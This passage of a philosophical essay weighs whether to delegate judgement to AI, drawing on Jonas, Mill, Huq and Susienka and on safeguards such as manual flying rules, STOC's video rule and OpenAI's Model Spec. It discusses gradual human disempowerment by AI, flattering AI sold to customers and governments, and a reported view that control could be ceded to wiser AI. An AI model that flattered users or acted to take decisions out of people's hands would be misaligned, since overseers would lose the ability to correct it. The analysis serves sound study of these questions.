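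Derek Parfit described a similar case in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together, they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The directors' position is harder than the torturers' because they have good reasons for what they do. A director who refused to delegate would probably expose his own claimants to more errors, and he could preserve the country's capacity only if enough others refused too.

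This is why it matters that Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy and applied it to "actions of the collective whole." A government could count the offices and stop the process at 160, or at a safer number. If it knew of the danger and did nothing, it would violate the imperative even if each director had acted reasonably. It would also breach the statesman's duty to hand on the possibility of politics.

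The same difficulty arises when the 200 offices are 200 countries, because no one has the authority to count them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. It notes that humanity has no central authority or explicit goals, and that it has been resilient because its many parts fail in different ways. Humanity can lose control gradually as local delegations accumulate, even if many of them are rational. If all countries rely on similar AI systems, humanity also loses some of the variety that has made it resilient.

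Jonas's imperative, though addressed to humanity as a whole, gives governments a duty to try to create the power to act together, which is less than he wanted. One could object that the imperative binds nobody, since humanity as a whole cannot decide anything. But governments can make agreements, and a government that could help to reach one and refuses is not in the same position as a director who acts alone.

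### How far AI has replaced participation

The clearest evidence of replacement comes from the companies that build AI. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. These companies employ a tiny part of the workforce, and programming suits AI unusually well, so their experience does not show how quickly AI will replace people in other work.

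When AI takes over people's work, they could lose influence they have used before. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. Employees could put pressure on the company because it needed them to write its software. If AI does most of that work, a similar protest today may have less effect, even though the engineers still have their jobs.

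Employment figures may not show this change. An engineer who approves code she no longer has time to understand still draws a salary, so economists count her pay as part of labour's share of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose additional measures, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For politics, they suggest tracking how complex legislation becomes and whether elections still affect outcomes.

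The rest of the argument is projection. AI's share of code at a few companies has been observed, but a collapse in wages across the economy and a state that can ignore its citizens are forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues explain why growing use of AI might lead to these outcomes, but they do not estimate how likely this is or how long it would take.

### The criticism that people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such forecasts treat society as a passive recipient of technology. The criticism covers the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People who expect to lose their jobs or freedom may organise against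 AI, and others whose income depends on AI companies may organise to defend it.

Jedlička also doubts that all countries would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger labour protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party controls companies more tightly. Early choices can also have lasting effects, as did Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a conflict between railways with different track widths. Jedlička expects the future to branch at many such points.

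The paper's title refers to a sudden social change that people cause because they expect a technological one. Bank customers who wrongly believe that their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A warning about AI can instead prevent what it predicts if enough people act on it. On this view, *Gradual Disempowerment* may make the outcome it describes less likely.

These criticisms are strong objections to the idea that disempowerment is inevitable, but weaker objections to the mechanism, as some of Jedlička's own examples show. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, lost after the government sent in troops and made machine-breaking a capital crime. The Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 were able to win limits on the use of AI because the studios still needed them. Resistance may therefore work best before AI has replaced the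 people who resist.

Jedlička concedes that, although societies have often corrected their course, this may seem normal to us only because we belong to the ones that survived. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt interrupted them. A revolt that came too late might fail, and its suppression could entrench the new order for decades.

### The reply that owners and governments would keep control

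*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. It argues that if human labour becomes worthless, income will go to the owners of capital, who will be people. They can have AI invest for them, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. As long as people have most of the money, they will also decide which cultural products succeed. It also doubts that the leaders of a few powerful states and companies could lose control if their AI systems warned them truthfully and were aligned, meaning roughly that the systems did what those leaders wanted.

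On this view, the more likely danger is that power becomes concentrated in a small elite. The notes estimate that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. *The Intelligence Curse* likewise predicts that powerful people will lose their incentive to care about everyone else, but argues that a deliberate effort could prevent this.

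Kulveit answered in the comments that formal power does not always remain real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government uses it. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. The objection is right about the history and weakens the comparison with a gradual, peaceful loss, but the example still shows that a title can outlast the power behind it by centuries.

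Which side is right matters less for Jonas's imperative than it might seem. If a few dozen owners and officials kept control, humanity as a whole would not be disempowered, but they would probably be too few to preserve political responsibility, just as a few hundred engineers would be. Concentrated power may be easier to reverse than a loss that affects everyone, since the people who hold it could share it, but they would have little reason to if they needed nothing from anyone else.

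### The reply that AI could represent people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. That AI could read a thousand-page bill overnight and tell a nurse how the bill would affect her. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates as a possible remedy, because people might need them to keep up with competitors who use AI.

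How much this would help depends on how the representatives compare with the other side's. If the nurse has one ordinary assistant and the ministry has 10,000 that are more capable, her assistant may lose every argument or be persuaded by the ministry's. It also matters whom the government's AI obeys. In the same comments, Kulveit argued that systems loyal to the state as an institution could leave politicians approving whatever the systems proposed, while systems loyal to a president could turn a republic into a personal dictatorship.

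Even good representatives might not tell people what they need to hear. The notes attempt the strongest argument that humans could be gradually disempowered, and it turned out more convincing than expected. In this scenario, companies are able to build truthful AI but sell systems that flatter customers, because customers prefer them. Governments choose AI that justifies their policies, and the few people who want honest advice cannot persuade the rest. According to the notes, this is still unlikely, because AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects.

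*How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a kind of corporation for AI agents, replies instead that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a strong reply as long as officials and police carry out an elected government's decisions. But it assumes that voting will remain effective when the state no longer needs voters for anything else, which Kulveit and colleagues dispute.

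Children, pensioners and many disabled people already receive support although they do no paid work. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* asks why modern economies support so many of them if institutions serve only people who are useful. Another replies that workers care about their relatives. That explains much of this support, but it also means that people without work now benefit from workers' influence. Nobody knows how well the support would survive if hardly anyone worked.

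The notes also argue that we can wait, because a gradual problem gives people time to study it and they will understand it better once it has begun. But waiting is safe only if people keep the skill and political power to respond, and the process would take these away. The notes add that it could be a grave mistake to withhold control from aligned AI that is wiser and less selfish than people. This is a reason to doubt that giving up control would be bad, not that it would happen.

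## Whether better decisions can justify handing over judgement

If an AI system decides better than people do, those who would suffer from human errors have good reason to want it in charge. If an official wrongly refuses a man an allowance, he gains nothing from the practice she got in taking responsibility. Jonas's imperative protects people in the future, but obeying it now would harm people like this man.

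### The case for the better judge

A captain who switches off his radar in fog to stay practised at navigating by sight puts his passengers at risk. Jonas's theory does not support this, because the captain is responsible for his passengers and because Jonas thought that people must try to make their knowledge match their power. By the same reasoning, a responsible doctor or official uses a machine if it judges better than a person would. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) cites research in which AI systems diagnosed better than many doctors, and notes that algorithms may make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges.

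A Kantian can similarly object that an office uses claimants as a means to its officials' moral education when it lets officials make avoidable mistakes so that they stay capable of judging.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) considers four possible reasons for giving everyone such a right: humans might be more accurate, people want to take part and give their reasons, machines may fail to consider the individual or to reason properly, and machine decisions may harm society as a whole. Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right, and that people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would include protection for due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

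Insisting on human judgement can do harm. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes because residents wanted people to choose where to dig. Huq reports that the human choices had a far lower success rate, so some households presumably kept bad pipes for longer. A right of appeal to a human can also add errors. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines that mainly wealthy parents challenge low grades their children deserved. If some of them win, the number of wrong grades rises. Huq would rather have reviewers examine how well the program performs overall.

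In response to calls to replace flawed humans with algorithms, Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Algorithms may eventually prove able to handle them, but Solove and Matsumi's other point holds however capable AI becomes. Automated decisions can favour what is easy to measure, and so change what the decision is about. Error rates have the same weakness, because someone must first define the right answer. If the benefits office counts every refusal that fits the form as correct, its error rate will not include the refusal of the man who can lift ten kilograms only once.

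Experts could largely solve this problem for benefit claims by examining a sample of claimants in person. This would not work for prison sentences, because there is no independent test of how many years a robbery deserves. Huq accepts that machines should not decide where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where the decision requires a morally charged judgement. The argument from accuracy is therefore strongest for decisions such as diagnoses and benefit claims, and much weaker for those that depend on what people ought to value.

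### What it costs to keep human judgement

In the benefits office, the system gets 2 per cent of claims wrong and officials get 6 per cent wrong. If the office reserves 500 of its 10,000 yearly claims for officials, they make 30 errors where the system would have made 10, which adds 20 errors a year. Reserving all 10,000 would add 400 errors, so the office avoids 380 of them by reserving only 500.

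The number of extra errors caused by the reserve would hardly rise if the system improved. Even compared with a perfect system, the reserve would add only the 30 errors that officials make. The number would rise if the officials got worse, for example to 40 if they were wrong about 10 per cent of the reserved claims and the system about 2 per cent.

Even a welfarist may think the reserve justifies the extra errors it causes. Suppose a faulty update raises the system's error rate to 20 per cent, and the supplier needs a year to repair it. The office makes 600 errors that year if practised officials can take over, and 2,000 otherwise. The reserve then prevents 1,400 errors, as many as it causes in 70 years, so it reduces errors overall if such a failure happens more than once every 70 years. This assumes that 500 claims a year are enough to keep the whole staff in practice, which the office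 would have to test.

The extra errors made while officials practise fall on claimants, many of whom are ill or poor. If half of the 20 extra errors are wrong refusals, ten people a year lose money they should have had. How fair this is depends partly on how the office chooses the claims. If it draws them by lot, every claimant has a one in 20 chance of getting a human decision and an added error risk of one in 500. If officials always get the claims that arrive on paper, people who cannot use a computer face an added risk of one in 25, and everyone else benefits from the reserve without sharing that risk.

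Teaching hospitals ask something similar of patients when trainees operate, because later patients will need surgeons. The patient can usually refuse, and a senior surgeon supervises. The benefits office could tell claimants the error rates for both software and officials, and ask who would like an official to decide. One in 20 might well say yes, since some people distrust software and others have circumstances that no form covers. If too few volunteered, parliament could approve choosing claimants by lottery. That would be weaker consent, because a claimant who is worse off under the lottery may have voted against it.

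Later generations would benefit from the reserve, but nobody can ask them whether they want it or whether they would accept losing the capacity for responsibility, whereas the office can ask the claimants.

The office could avoid the extra errors by letting the system correct the officials' decisions afterwards, but then the officials would only be practising. If they are to decide real claims, the office has to let some of their mistakes stand.

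### Delegating as a responsible choice

Defenders of delegation can also deny that it means giving up responsibility. Patients rely on their doctors' judgement, and voters leave most laws to a government they have elected. Choosing a good delegate seems to be one way of acting responsibly.

In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, the anarchist Wolff (1970) agreed only in part. He held that taking responsibility means making the final decision about what one ought to do. A responsible person may take advice but has to see for himself that it is good, just as a mathematician accepts a colleague's proof by following it. A patient who simply does what her doctor prescribes therefore gives up some of her autonomy, which Wolff thought reasonable because she does so only in matters of health. But he insisted that people who submit to another person's will are still responsible for what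 they do.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that recognising when somebody else should decide can be a wise use of one's autonomy rather than a loss of it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out Raz's conditions for legitimate authority. Following the authority must help a person act on the reasons that already apply to her better than she otherwise would. The authority must base its orders on those reasons. Acting correctly must also matter more in that case than deciding for oneself, which rules out letting an expert choose one's husband. In a later essay, Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, but Kirby finds that this conflicts with other parts of Raz's work.

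An official who follows the system because she knows its error rate would be using her judgement in Raz's way. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) recommends less complete deference, in which she treats the AI's output as one reason among others and not as a replacement for her judgement. In the benefits office the two approaches would usually lead to the same decision, since she is usually wrong when she disagrees with the system. But the second approach requires her to form her own opinion, which keeps her in practice.

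Wolff's patient and the person in Raz's theory delegate decisions about their own actions, whereas the official delegates a duty she owes to somebody else. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability, but if Wolff is right, the official cannot transfer responsibility for the decision to delegate. Buddeberg, following Apel, argues that people share a responsibility that underlies every task they assign, so they must keep examining whether they have assigned each task well. To do this, they need to know enough to choose a good delegate and notice if it starts to do badly, and they need to be able to take the task back.

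A patient can rarely check a diagnosis, but other doctors can, and they have also tested and licensed the doctor who made it. The ministry knows that its system gets 2 per cent of claims wrong because experts once checked a sample. If those experts retire without successors, the ministry will be relying on an old figure for a system that has since changed.

A ministry may also delegate more than it realises. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. Managers who choose from a list of options drawn up by an AI system may have only formal authority. They thought they were getting advice, so they never made a responsible choice to delegate the decision.

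Opposition parties and journalists help voters watch a government because they gain by exposing its mistakes. An AI system needs similar critics, who can judge a claim independently and have a reason to look for errors, whereas its supplier has an interest in overlooking them.

Voters can also dismiss a government without abolishing the state. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly holds that a user who lets an AI agent act in an online account must be able to end the agent's authority and keep the account. Otherwise the delegation begins to resemble a transfer of the account. A benefits office fails this test if it would have to stop paying benefits to get rid of its AI system, even if its contract lets it cancel at a month's notice.

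Being able to switch between several AI suppliers would protect a society against a bad one. But if AI cannot bear responsibility, a society that can only choose between AI systems has nobody left to take decisions back from AI. A patient who loses confidence in her doctor can go to another without studying medicine, but she still relies on a person who can bear responsibility, and so does a voter who changes governments.

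### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

Some choices defeat their own purpose even if the person making them is well informed. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill explained why the law would not enforce a contract in which a man sold himself into slavery. Mill thought society should normally let people decide about their own lives, partly because a voluntary choice is evidence that they want what they choose, or can at least endure it. But "it is not freedom," he wrote, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." Someone who sells himself gives up every later choice, so his staying is no longer evidence that he wants to stay.

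The argument applies even if the master is kind, because the slave still cannot leave. It therefore also applies to a benevolent AI system that people could never dismiss. Even if they praised it in every survey, that would be weaker evidence in its favour than re-election is for a government, because they could not act on a different opinion.

Most delegation resembles the slavery contract only slightly. Mill thought his reasons against that contract applied much more widely, but he added that the necessities of life limit them everywhere. A woman cannot undo an operation, but afterwards she can choose as freely as before. A country that could never again assess benefit claims without AI would still decide about its taxes, wars and schools. The resemblance becomes close if people give up the decisions through which they control all the others, or so many decisions that little remains for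 them to decide.

Permanent delegation is in one way worse than Mill's example of a man who gives up his own freedom. A generation that permanently hands over its judgement also gives up the freedom of later generations, who did not agree to this. Constitutions bind later generations too, but most include a procedure for amendment.

### Someone to bear the moral weight

Judges and doctors have duties to particular people, and Susienka argues that a correct decision alone does not fulfil those duties. The argument starts from Stephen Darwall's concept of recognition respect, which people deserve as persons, whatever their merits. A defendant receives this respect only if someone endorses the sentence for him in particular, knowing what it will do to his life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A judge who merely reports a sentence that software chose does not bear that weight, even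 if every other judge would have passed the same sentence.

Susienka thinks software cannot bear this duty either, because it has no self-consciousness and does not share the vulnerability that makes people capable of compassion. Even if software could, judges might have no right to pass on a duty that arises from their own relationship with the defendant.

A defendant can get the right sentence from a court that shows him no respect, so accuracy does not answer this argument. But accuracy can matter more than respect. Imagine that human judges convict 6 of every 100 innocent defendants and an AI system convicts 2. An innocent man whom only the human judge would convict could hardly accept ten years in prison for the sake of that respect. A guilty man whom both would convict has more reason to want the human judge. The court cannot choose a judge to suit each defendant, because it does not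 yet know who is guilty.

Susienka defends a right to a human decision, but concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option and that someone who has suffered from biased courts might prefer an AI judge. On that view, people should be able to have an AI judge if they wish, so a defendant can apparently waive the right. This deals with many of the hardest cases, but not those in which the victim wants a human judge and the defendant does not.

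Susienka's objection that AI judges people by statistics about others is weaker. A human judge also relies on what she remembers of similar defendants, and does so less systematically. Susienka claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, but a patient has an excellent reason to take a drug that cures 90 of every 100 people with his condition.

It is also unclear how much of the work of making a decision a person has to do to be responsible for it. A doctor who relies on a blood test can still recommend an operation as her own judgement, because she understands the result and could advise against operating. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), a simulated AI that was always right either let participants choose from six actions or disabled all but four, two or one of them as unsafe. The paper calls such restrictions a dilemma, since they can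 make people safer but may remove the moral responsibility that was the reason for having a human overseer. An overseer left with a single action cannot prefer it to another, however deeply she cares about the people affected.

Human judges do not always show recognition either. A judge who hears 60 bail cases in a morning barely has time to look at each defendant. If the court left parking fines to software, its judges might have time to consider what a prison sentence means for the person in front of them. Susienka's argument can therefore support delegating some decisions as well as leaving others to people.

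### Three verdicts

A welfare maximiser would delegate a decision whenever this made people better off overall, counting the risk of failure and any distress at having a machine decide. They would keep a human reserve only if it prevented more harm than it caused. They would not object to permanent delegation as such, but would want a way to reverse it in case the system failed.

Jonas remarks that people lose some of their dignity "each time" an impersonal mechanism solves a human problem for them. An absolute reading of this remark forbids every such loss, so even a perfectly accurate system may not decide a single benefit claim. But Jonas was writing about behaviour control, and his approval of some psychiatric treatment suggests that he allowed exceptions. The absolute reading also protects the dignity of officials at the expense of the people who depend on them, which fits badly with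 the rest of his theory.

One reading, based on the negative form of the imperative, sets a threshold. It permits partial, revocable delegation but forbids delegation that would leave later generations unable to bear responsibility or to regain that ability. Preventing errors is a good reason to delegate below that threshold, but neither fewer errors nor the comfort of people who no longer know what they have lost can justify crossing it.

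The threshold reading is the most plausible of the three, although it has two weaknesses. Each office can stay below the threshold while all of them together cross it, so governments have to apply it to the total. It can also require large sacrifices. If only a small reserve is necessary, a society can keep its capacity for responsibility by accepting 20 errors a year in each office. But if doctors could stay competent only by making every diagnosis themselves, the same principle might lead to thousands of deaths. The duty to future people that Jonas describes would then conflict with the duty he describes to the vulnerable people now in our power, and his theory gives no way to weigh one against the other.

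### A prescription, a sentence and a budget

The three views differ more as a decision depends less on prediction and more on values.

| Decision | Welfare-maximising view | Absolute reading | Threshold reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a prescription | Delegate if patients do better | Do not delegate | Delegate while doctors can resume the work |
| Sentencing an offender | Delegate if this reduces crime and suffering overall | Do not delegate | Let AI advise, and perhaps decide minor cases |
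| Dividing a national budget | Delegate if welfare rises | Do not delegate | Let AI forecast and draft, but keep parliament able to decide |

Utah was the first American state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, and its medical board wants the pilot stopped (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). A welfarist would weigh the harm from wrong renewals against the harm to patients who run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. On the threshold reading, the pilot is acceptable if it is safe, because Utah can end it and doctors elsewhere still renew prescriptions. On the absolute reading, it would be unacceptable even if it saved lives, unless a repeat prescription is too technical to count as a human problem. Susienka's objection hardly applies to a routine renewal, but it would apply to a system that refused someone a life-saving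 treatment.

In October 2026 Utah also authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne. According to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), doctors must review every case, which makes this look more cautious than the renewals. But if that review becomes nominal, the state will have delegated more than its rules suggest.

Quebec's courts have strictly limited how judges may use AI, after a newspaper reported that a judge's AI-written decision cited cases that did not exist. Under the guidelines, described in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026), judges may use AI to correct or translate their own text, but not to assess evidence, decide the outcome or draft the reasons. For sentencing, this has much the same effect as the absolute reading. It goes further than the threshold reading requires, since a country could let AI set fines for minor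 offences and still have plenty of judges able to sentence. The threshold reading would not even rule out a single life sentence imposed by AI, because one case does not threaten anybody's future capacity. Susienka's argument explains what would be wrong with such a sentence.

The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira asks whether a court's duty to give reasons limits how far AI can take over judging, according to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). If the reasons must be the judge's own, a judge who signs a text written by AI has given none, however good the text is. The law may do little to make judges give their own reasons. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026) reports a ruling that judicial immunity, which generally protects judges from lawsuits over their decisions, covered a judge accused of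 relying entirely on AI for an order.

Passing sentence can also show a judge that the law itself is unjust. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. Even if a welfarist had the system flag sentences that seem too harsh, somebody would still have to decide whether to change the law, and that decision might be harder for people who had never sentenced anyone.

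Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and suggests asking how far mistrust between people explains this. An AI system could probably forecast the effects of a budget better than most members of parliament. But nobody can judge whether a budget is mistaken until somebody decides how many school places are worth one hip operation. If people make that choice, they keep the most important part of the decision. A welfarist who lets the system make that choice too has delegated the choice of what counts as welfare.

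An AI system could be used to represent future people in every debate, which might help with Jonas's problem that they have no lobby. But Jonas thought we must first ask what insight into values should represent the future, and the system's designers would have to decide what positions it should present on future people's behalf. On the threshold reading, the system could advise parliament but not replace it, because later generations also have an interest in being able to govern.

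The threshold is lowest in politics because parliament controls the other delegations. If Utah's pilot goes wrong, the state can end it, and if a court relies too heavily on AI, legislators can change the rules. But if parliament could no longer reject the system's budget, it could not take back control of spending, or pay for the doctors and judges needed to take back decisions in medicine and the courts.

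## Ways of delegating that keep people responsible

If a parliament votes to take sentencing or medicine back from AI, somebody has to be able to do the work. Pilots, mathematicians and banks already have rules meant to keep people able to do what machines normally do for them, or at least to answer for it. Most of these safeguards protect only one or two components of the capacity for responsibility. For example, a doctor could keep all her skill but have no authority to use it.

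### Flying by hand

Autopilots fly modern airliners for most of nearly every journey. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover quickly from a dangerous situation, and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. In 2022 it published fuller guidance in an advisory circular on managing the flight path. The circular recommends that airlines train pilots in manual flying and let them practise it on ordinary flights, but airlines do not have to follow this advice.

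Some practice is compulsory. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator. Since March 2019, they have also had to rehearse rare emergencies in a simulator, including flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the problem that the crew of Air France Flight 447 failed to handle.

This kind of practice protects people's knowledge of consequences and their causal power. A pilot can always switch off the autopilot, but doing so does not help if he cannot fly the aircraft himself.

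Research supports regular practice but has not established how often people need it. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' handling of a simulator was related to how much they had recently flown by hand. Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined many experiments on skill loss and found that after more than a year without practice, the average person did worse than about 92 per cent of people had done at the end of training. Cognitive skills faded more than physical ones. Most of these people had only just learned the skill before the break, so experts may keep theirs for longer.

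The landing rule therefore mainly exercises the skills that last best. Pilots can make three good landings in 90 days without having to keep track of their position unaided or recognise a failed instrument, the tasks that pilots struggled with when Casner and colleagues tested them. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no adequate process for assessing how well pilots could fly by hand or monitor the automation.

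The benefits office would face the same problem if it reserved 500 claims a year for its staff. With five officials, each would decide 100 reserved claims a year. If only one claim in 100 involves a misleading answer like that of the man with the bad back, each official would see about one such claim a year. The office would have to add difficult cases from its files as exercises, much as airlines use simulators to practice for emergencies. Yao likewise recommends giving newcomers hard cases and giving experienced staff time to review borderline results instead of just signing them.

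### Proof that authors understand their work

In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced with AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. A computer has checked some of the proofs, including that one, but the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote the day after the release that people had understood almost none of them. Researchers can now publish a true theorem without knowing why it is true, just as an official can sign a correct decision without knowing anything about the claimant.

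The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has introduced new rules for 2027. One reason STOC gives is that authors who do not understand their papers cannot answer basic questions after a talk. Each submission must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors may use AI, but they must disclose how, put their names to the paper while reviewers are still judging it, and let the organisers publish it. Nobody may submit more than five papers.

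STOC's video presentations last 20 to 30 minutes, and the author has to be visible. The instructions allow an author to use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

These rules protect knowledge of consequences and readiness to answer. The committee calls them experiments, and nobody yet knows how well they work, because the conference will not tell authors which papers it has accepted until February 2027. The five-paper limit has not kept submissions down. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, and STOC lists 1,665, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. If all of them came with videos, the recordings would run for 555 to about 830 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members, so the members could watch them all between them. If most go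 unwatched, authors will have less reason to prepare them seriously.

Authors can also fake understanding in a video by rehearsing a script that AI wrote, since nobody interrupts them. For hiring, a group of theory faculty has proposed a test that is harder to fake. Their statement, quoted in Fortnow (2026), *How Will We Judge?*, asks departments to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand their papers, for example in a blackboard talk. To discourage mass production of papers, departments would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. Fortnow doubts that departments can rely on paperwork instead, because candidates will word their AI disclosures carefully once these affect who gets a job, and AI now seems to write many recommendation letters.

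Yao has a similar objection to making students hand in every prompt they typed, because this produces a long record that nobody reads. Yao prefers a short oral defence or a new problem to solve on the spot. The benefits office could do the same by picking ten signed decisions a month and asking the official, without notice, why she agreed. If she can only report that the system recommended the decision, her approval was nominal.

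FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026. For 2027, authors may use it if they disclose this and take full responsibility for the work (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). The new rule makes authors answerable for their papers, but it does not ensure that they are able to answer for the AI-generated text.

### Tools that ask first

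A designer can also build practice into the AI system. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. These people were less likely to follow wrong advice, but they least liked the designs that helped them most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

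Gajos and Mamykina (2022) gave some people making decisions about nutrition an explanation of the relevant facts but no recommendation, so they had to draw the conclusion themselves. These people learned something about nutrition, while those who also received a recommendation did not. The result fits the Turkish school trial of a chatbot that gave hints.

Asking people to record a provisional opinion before they see the AI's can make them reluctant to change their minds. When Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had veterinary radiologists do this, the radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. In the benefits office, where an official who disagrees with the system is usually wrong, this reluctance would cost claimants money. The office could still have the official record her opinion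 for practice, but follow the system's recommendation unless she has information it lacks.

All three experiments used AI systems far weaker than today's, but this matters little here because they tested when people see advice and how much of it they see. More seriously, they measured performance over a short period, so they cannot show whether such designs preserve skill for years. They also tested knowledge more than receptivity. To protect receptivity, the office might show the official the claimant's own words before the system's summary, but this is a guess that would need testing.

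These tools are easy to defeat. An official with six minutes for each claim can type "refuse" into the box for her own opinion and press the button as before, so an office that buys such a tool also has to give its staff time to think about each claim.

### Human agency in OpenAI's Model Spec

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including human agency. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the human agency value as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", which is close to what Jonas called enabling care.

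A model that understands people well could also start deciding for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what he would decide as a decision he has already made. The model must also support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, which protects their causal power.

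Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. Suppose the man with the estranged brother asks for a finished message every time he writes to him. OpenAI calls faithfulness to what people want the foundation of the Spec, and he clearly wants the message. A model could offer to help him draft the next one himself, but if he refuses, faithfulness conflicts with agency.

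OpenAI also leaves much of the choice to its customers. Its new guidance on agency consists of defaults, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change most of the rules. A company could therefore build an app that always supplies the finished answer. It would have a commercial reason to do so, because users in the study of Claude conversations gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

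OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Even if they did, a model would be assessing what helps one person in one conversation. It would have no information that a ministry had stopped training assessors or that 160 offices already depended on the same few teachers.

### Decisions reserved for people

Some decisions may be too important to delegate to AI, however well the system is designed. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to decide that a patient's treatment is not medically necessary, so health insurers cannot leave that decision to software.

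Reserving a decision for a person by law protects their causal power, because they can still refuse, but it does not protect their judgement. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using a computer program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. If the figures are right, a rule that only doctors may reject claims would have changed nothing, because doctors were already rejecting them. The EU's rules on human oversight have a similar weakness. A reserved decision therefore needs a minimum review time, which an inspector can measure, as well as a signature.

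The list of decisions reserved for people has to be short. If the system judges better than people do, each reserved decision loses some accuracy, and people who must approve everything will examine very little of it carefully. The strongest candidates for the list are decisions that control other decisions, such as who may switch a system off, what it should aim at and how to divide a budget.

Mathematicians are debating whether to reserve some decisions for people in this way. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) objects that researchers who ask what will happen to mathematics make themselves spectators, and urges them to ask what they want to happen. Aaronson, who published the essay on his blog, describes its theme as deciding which mathematics is interesting and worth doing, which he calls a last stronghold for human mathematicians. No proof checker can make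 that choice for them, because verifying that a theorem is true doesn't show whether it is interesting.

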